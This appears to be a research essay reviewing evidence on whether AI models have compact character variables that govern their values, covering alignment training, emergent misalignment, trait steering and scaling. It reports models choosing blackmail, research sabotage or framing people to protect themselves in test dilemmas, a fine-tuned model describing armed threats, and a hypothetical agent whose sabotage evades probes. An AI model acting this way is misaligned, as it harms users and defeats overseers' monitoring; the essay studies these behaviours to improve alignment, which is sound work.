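If a few thousand flawed programs can make a model's character worse, examples of good conduct should be able to improve it just as broadly, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time on average.

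| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of training text | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Avoiding the bad option in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the ethical reasons explained | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

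Training on ten thousand examples of doing the right thing in almost the same situation as the test helped surprisingly little. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The advice data matched the best of these with 1/28 of the text, even though the Assistant in it only talks to a user and never has to act. In Kutasov and colleagues' wider automated audit of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best, while training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

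The advice result would be expected if the model has a broad variable for ethical character. But the advice was for users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, which is close to the subject of the test, though in a different format. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step that rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the model took the bad option 19% of the time.

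Earlier safety training for Claude consisted mostly of conversations in which the Assistant had no tools. This training worked in chats but did not carry over well to agents that could act. If harmlessness were one variable with the same value everywhere, the training should have carried over. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced the problem, even though the tools did not help with the user's request. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

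Later evidence is less encouraging than the advice result. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, observed that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training on Tice and colleagues' artificial documents about AI systems. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, training on good or bad examples made no substantial difference.

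The contrast with emergent misalignment is partly due to different standards of success. Malice in a fifth of a model's answers is a striking result, but safety training that leaves a fifth of the bad actions has failed. Conditioning may explain some of the remaining contrast. Sonnet 4 already avoided the bad option 78% of the time, so each further example of avoiding it favours a character who always does so by only about 1.3 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for malice in the invented case of the flawed program. At 1.3 to 1, 10,000 examples would still be enough to distinguish a principled Assistant from an unprincipled one, but they can't rule out an Assistant that has only learned to recognise this kind of trap. Explaining the reasons for avoiding the bad option helps distinguish that Assistant from a principled one. This fits the drop from 15% to 3%, although it is an explanation after the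 fact.

### Can a variable exist without governing behaviour?

A network can have a compact variable for a trait and still not behave accordingly, most simply because later layers make little use of the variable. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes for truthfulness steered poorly, and the features that fine-tuning changed most in Vetter and colleagues' models were not the most influential. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. If so, researchers could check a variable's connections before relying on it.

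A variable may also affect many behaviours but take different values in different contexts. Suppose a network computes one number for how scrupulous the Assistant is, and every later decision depends on it. Fine-tuning on dilemmas about blackmail could teach the network to raise that number only when a prompt looks like a blackmail test. Steering would still change many kinds of behaviour because it sets the number directly. Broad effects from steering are therefore compatible with narrow effects from training, and the poor results of some alignment training are not evidence against a compact variable. But such a variable is less useful to developers than they might hope, because they also have to control what sets it.

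Behavioural tests suggest that context sets some traits. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined traits purely by what models do. They distinguished traits that stay constant throughout an interaction from traits that mirror the model's own earlier behaviour. Truthfulness and harmfulness could be either, depending on the circumstances.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring activity along the relevant direction in situations where alignment training failed to carry over. If the activity had not changed, the training would have failed to change the variable there. If the activity had changed but the behaviour had not, something else might be controlling the behaviour, such as a separate habit of writing insecure code. Even then, the variable might have moved too little to have a noticeable effect. On Bigelow and colleagues'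 scale, raising the log-odds of a malicious persona from −10 to −5 is a large change inside the network but raises the probability of a malicious answer only from about 0.005% to 0.7%, which a test with a few dozen questions would usually miss.

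## Whether value dispositions should stay compact as models scale

Most experiments on trait directions used models far smaller than the best current ones, so forecasts for larger models have to rest partly on the explanation for why these directions form. A model predicts text better if it estimates the traits of writers and characters. Many of those traits occur together in human writing, and a direction is a convenient way to store an estimate that many parts of the network use. This explanation doesn't depend on the model being small, but it concerns the people in the training text, so it is a better guide to how a model represents human traits than to the goals a finished assistant will have.

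### Three claims about larger models

The forecast that value dispositions will stay compact combines three claims.

- *Representation.* Larger models will still represent human traits compactly, so that one can read a trait along a direction and specify it in few bits.
- *Main axes.* Larger models will draw finer distinctions between people, but a few broad axes, such as warmth, will still account for much of the variation among traits.
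- *Control.* Those same axes will govern the model's own values, meaning what the Assistant aims at and refuses.

The argument from pretraining most strongly supports the claim about representation. A larger model predicts text better, and a writer's honesty or malice remains useful evidence about what comes next. Specifying a character should also still take few bits, since picking one of a million equally common kinds of writer takes only about twenty.

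An ideal predictor would use every distinction that improves its predictions, however fine, so broad axes last only if traits continue to occur together in the text. The explanation doesn't predict how many axes there will be, or that every model will have the same ones.

The claim about control has the least support. Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting saints and murderers, so it can't determine which traits the Assistant will have. For the claim to hold, post-training would have to build the Assistant from existing character variables, and those variables would have to determine its choices. But a model can perform a trait without acting on it. *Where is the Mind?* describes work by Berczi and Kim (2026), who found that an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but stopped refusing when they induced the character more deeply.

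### Correlation matters more than the number of traits

Suppose a model distinguishes K traits, each with the same variance, and every pair has correlation r. The first principal component, or main axis, then covers this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

| Traits (K) | Correlation (r) | Share of the main axis | Effective rank | Axes needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 46% | 4.1 | 5 |
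| 100 | 0.4 | 41% | 5.9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 40% | 6.2 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 19% | 9.2 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 11% | 50 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 91 | 667 |

With a correlation of 0.4, going from 100 traits to 1,000 lowers the main axis's share by only about half a percentage point. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 cuts the share by about three quarters. The main axis's dominance therefore depends more on how traits correlate in text than on how many of them a model can tell apart. When correlations differ between pairs of traits, using their average in the formula gives a lower bound on the share.

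The number of axes needed to explain 70% of the variance grows in proportion to the number of traits. A larger model could need many more axes to describe people almost completely, even if its main axis stayed as strong as before.

A falling share of variance can be misleading too. Suppose a model tracks 100 traits that correlate at 0.4, then learns 900 finer ones that correlate at only 0.1 with one another and with the original hundred. The main axis now explains about 10% of the variance across all 1,000 traits, down from 41% across the first 100. But the original traits are still just as closely related, and an axis fitted to them alone still explains 41%. To find out whether an axis has weakened, researchers need to measure the same traits in every model.

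Published results fall at both ends of the table. The main axis of Geng and colleagues' 385 traits explained 37% of the variance, roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.37. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.09 between trait directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. These results depend more on the choice of traits than on the models, since *Persona Non Grata* used the Big Five, which psychologists arrived at by looking for factors that overlap little. Its average could also conceal positive and negative cosines that cancel out.

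### Reasons for the axes to last

The correlations are a property of the text. If cruel characters in novels also tend to lie, that pattern is in the training data whether the network has a billion parameters or a trillion. The truth direction in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks similarly depended on true statements appearing near other true ones, which doesn't change with model size.

The broad axis remains useful even when a model has finer knowledge. When many traits all correlate with one another at r, the axis explains only slightly more than a fraction r of the variation in each, so at 0.4 it leaves nearly 60% of the variation in people's honesty about money unexplained. A larger model may be better at predicting the rest, but only after it reads something about how the person deals with money. Until then, the broad axis provides the best available guess.

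Factoring, or tracking each trait separately, saves dimensions. Shai and colleagues argue that frontier models will be under "extreme pressure" to factor, since the alternative requires exponentially more dimensions than any residual stream has. This supports the claim about representation more than the one about main axes, because a network that factors still adds dimensions for each new trait. But the two claims are compatible. A network could store honesty and kindness in perpendicular directions and still have a main axis of goodness, because kind characters would also tend to be honest.

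Later models also train on text about earlier assistants. Marks and colleagues suggest that this text may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that each new generation of models can use. That would make the Assistant easier to specify, but its traits need not be related in the way human traits are. If people mostly describe assistants as polite and sometimes wrong, politeness will be poor evidence of accuracy in an assistant, even if it remains good evidence in a person.

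### Reasons for the axes to weaken

Superposition and factoring both save space, and a larger network has less need to save it because it has more dimensions. Shai and colleagues' networks factored even when they had spare dimensions, but they had only five hidden processes to track.

Training also continues to reward finer predictions after a network has learned the broad ones. Once the network predicts that a dishonest character will lie, its remaining errors are about when he lies and to whom. Shai and colleagues' networks added dimensions late in training for a similar reason. Larger models usually train on more text, which gives them more chances to learn about rare traits. Ravfogel and colleagues' networks took longer to separate truth from falsehood when falsehoods were rarer, so a longer training run might produce variables for kinds of dishonesty that a shorter one misses.

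Machine-written text could weaken or strengthen the correlations between traits. Assistants tend to be courteous whether or not they are right, so a corpus full of their answers would weaken the link between courtesy and honesty. But models also exaggerate the links between human traits. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) showed 14 models the answers that 272 Taiwanese students gave to one questionnaire, and had the models predict each student's answers to six others. After correction for measurement error, correlations between traits were about 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong in the predictions of models with at least 7 billion parameters as in the students' own answers.

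If that exaggeration carried over into ordinary machine-written text, a human correlation of 0.3 might become 0.39 in the corpus. The main axis of 100 traits would then explain 40% of the variance instead of 31%. But questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to stories and advice, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### Will values still come from a persona?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their persona selection model will hold as training grows. They expect the idea that post-training merely brings out what pretraining taught to become less accurate as developers do more post-training. They are less sure that networks will stop reusing personas, since that might require tasks that no humanlike character fits, such as interpreting genomic data or operating equipment in hundreds of factories. Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and they had no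 sense that persona-based predictions became less accurate that year, though this is only an impression. They also find it plausible that their model could become much less useful.

The claim about control therefore depends on reward-based training continuing to act mainly through the Assistant's character. A reward for finishing a task is the same whether the network earns it by making the Assistant more diligent or by learning a strategy that belongs to no character. With such a strategy, a model could pursue its task ruthlessly while every trait direction indicated kindness. Little published evidence bears on this. Herrmann and colleagues found a lower effective rank for their persona directions in a reasoning model than in an ordinary chat model of the same size and family. Reasoning training apparently doesn't have to add dimensions, but this result doesn't directly test reward-based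 training, because DeepSeek trained the reasoning model to imitate another model's reasoning instead of rewarding it for results.

### Fractured representations

A more basic objection is that better performance may not bring better internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that output a pixel's colour from its position. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people guided the evolution of images over many generations. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The Picbreeder network had acquired left–right symmetry early in its ancestry and built the skull on it, whereas the trained network had learned the two sides separately.

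Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing a piece also affects unrelated things. They suspect that large language models have the same fault. A model might then have one mechanism for honesty about medicine and another for honesty about money, and training one would not improve the other.

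Larger models might have less fragmented representations, or the fragmentation might only be harder to detect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could count office supplies but not animals, while GPT-4 could count both. GPT-4 may have learned a single procedure for counting, or it may have learned enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Its correct answers are consistent with both. Likewise, a larger model that is honest on every topic in a test might have one variable for honesty or many.

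A probe might not distinguish a compact variable from a collection of narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose activity contained a readable map of the board. Later analysis found that the network computed the map with many narrow rules, some of which applied only when particular squares were occupied. A direction for honesty could similarly give correct readings in familiar situations and fail where none of its underlying rules applied.

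The skull example is weak evidence about language models because each of those networks learned a single image, whereas a language model encounters honesty in millions of different settings. Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples might lead a network to unify its concepts, and Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for optimism. Both groups worked with small networks on artificial tasks.

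If the objection is right, value dispositions should fracture most often where training data is sparse. Human writing contains many examples of ordinary honesty and cruelty, but much less about how an AI system should behave when it can coordinate with thousands of copies of itself. The objection therefore counts more against the claim about control than against the claim about representation.

### Measurements across model sizes

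An early result suggested that traits become more unified as models grow. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how three LLaMA-2 models represent simple true and false statements. In the 7-billion-parameter model, representations of number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, the direction was the same for both. Probes trained on one topic also worked better on other topics in the larger models.

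The causal tests were less consistent. When Marks and Tegmark added a difference-of-means direction from number comparisons to false statements about Spanish words, it moved the 13-billion-parameter model 26% of the way towards treating them as true, and the 70-billion-parameter model 66% of the way. A direction from statements about cities moved the smaller model 77% of the way and the larger one 58%. The truth of a statement also differs from the honesty of a speaker. Lampinen and colleagues later found that factuality readings depended more on the conversation in larger Gemma 3 models, so a direction can apply to more topics without becoming more stable.

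Hsu and colleagues compared trait directions with human correlations more directly. They computed a direction for each of 16 questionnaire scales, such as loneliness and extraversion, and checked whether scales that correlated among students had similar directions. The match was close to zero in post-trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, but 0.42 in the 7-billion version of Qwen 2.5 and 0.66 in the 14-billion version. Some of this increase may reflect noise, since the directions in the small models were unreliable.

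The match was 0.14 or lower in all seven base models, which counts against the idea that pretraining alone produces the human structure. But the match may be low because base models fail to carry the respondent's character over from the questionnaire answers they are given to the open-ended questions that follow. When Hsu and colleagues instead used linear probes to predict answers to individual items, base models reproduced the human pattern about as well as post-trained ones. However, the probes learned from the students' real answers, which could account for much of that resemblance. The origin of the structure is therefore still unclear, and having base models read ordinary stories would be a fairer test.

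The number of dimensions seems to grow slowly with model size. Lu and colleagues needed the fewest role components for their smallest model and the most for their largest, but each model came from a different developer. Qin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within one family, Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version has about nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion version, but its effective rank was only 1.7 times as high, at 8.56. Two points are very little to extrapolate from, but if the trend continued, a model twenty times larger than the 70-billion version would have an effective rank of about 18, still tiny compared with the thousands of dimensions in its residual stream.

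*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) examined how models with 72 and 90 billion parameters represent personas described in increasing detail. The descriptions began with only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. As they became richer, the points representing the personas moved closer together in plots of three principal components. The added detail could still have spread out along other components. The contraction may also mean that the models were ignoring the detail rather than organising it.

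Studies disagree on whether steering has less effect in larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered chat models with a direction for refusing harmful requests and found a smaller effect in larger models. Their fitted curve puts the peak effect at about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion and 0.08 for the 70-billion. The curve fits three constants to only three points, so its shape means little, and nearly all of the drop comes between the two smaller models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 and the average effect more than tripled before levelling off. Neither study tested a broad trait, since the first steered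 one behaviour, refusal, and the second steered concepts that correspond to single words.

Most published measurements of trait directions come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Where is the Mind?* estimates that frontier systems are at least 20 times the size of Llama 3 70B. Frontier systems also get far more post-training, so size is not the only difference.

### Broader misalignment in larger models

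Emergent misalignment offers some evidence about control in models closer to the frontier. If one character variable governs more of a model's behaviour as the model grows, training on a narrow kind of misconduct should affect larger models more broadly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed them. One copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

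Misalignment increased with model size (correlation 0.67). Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both training runs. For training on medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

The claim about control predicts this, but size may not be the cause. The largest models also differ from the small ones in design and post-training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. There is also no general threshold at 200 billion parameters, since Vetter and colleagues used subtly harmful advice to produce broad misalignment in models of 7 to 27 billion.

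The timing is harder to explain. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint at which no misalignment was detectable. If a shift towards malice were the easiest way to learn to write insecure code, the misalignment should have appeared early. But work by Turner and colleagues (2025), cited in *Where is the Mind?*, found that adjusting a persona direction lowers the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour does. Both results could be right if a persona variable starts changing long before it affects what a model writes, as the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o. Measuring activity along the persona direction at each of Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints would test this.

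Even a strong link between model size and emergent misalignment would support only part of the claim about control. It would show that bad training can change a large model's character broadly, but deliberate alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### What would count against each claim

The claim about representation would be weakened if traits became harder to read along a direction as models grew. To test this, researchers could train models of different sizes on the same text and fit a linear probe for honesty on one topic in each. If the probe transferred worse to other topics as size increased, while a more complex classifier still worked, honesty would be splitting into local variables or becoming less linearly represented. A failure on one kind of dishonesty would be weaker evidence, since the probe might have been tracking something other than honesty.

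Researchers can test the claim about main axes by giving base models of increasing size the same human-written passages and measuring the same list of traits. A steady fall in the share of variance that the leading axes explain, say from 41% to 11%, would count heavily against the claim. It would not count heavily against the claim if larger models needed more axes to explain 70% of the variance, or if the leading axes' share fell only after someone added finer traits to the list. If the share fell only in models trained on newer text, changes in the corpus would be a more likely cause than size.

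The strongest evidence against the claim about control would be a model that behaves maliciously while its character variables indicate otherwise. Suppose a reward-trained agent sabotages its users' work, but a malice probe that still detects villains in stories gives a normal reading on the Assistant. If steering the agent along the probe's direction changed its tone but not the sabotage, the sabotage would have to come from something the probe does not measure. A faulty probe could explain a single case. But if such cases became more common with more reward-based training, across several kinds of misconduct and several independently built probes, the axes learned from human text would no longer control the model's values.
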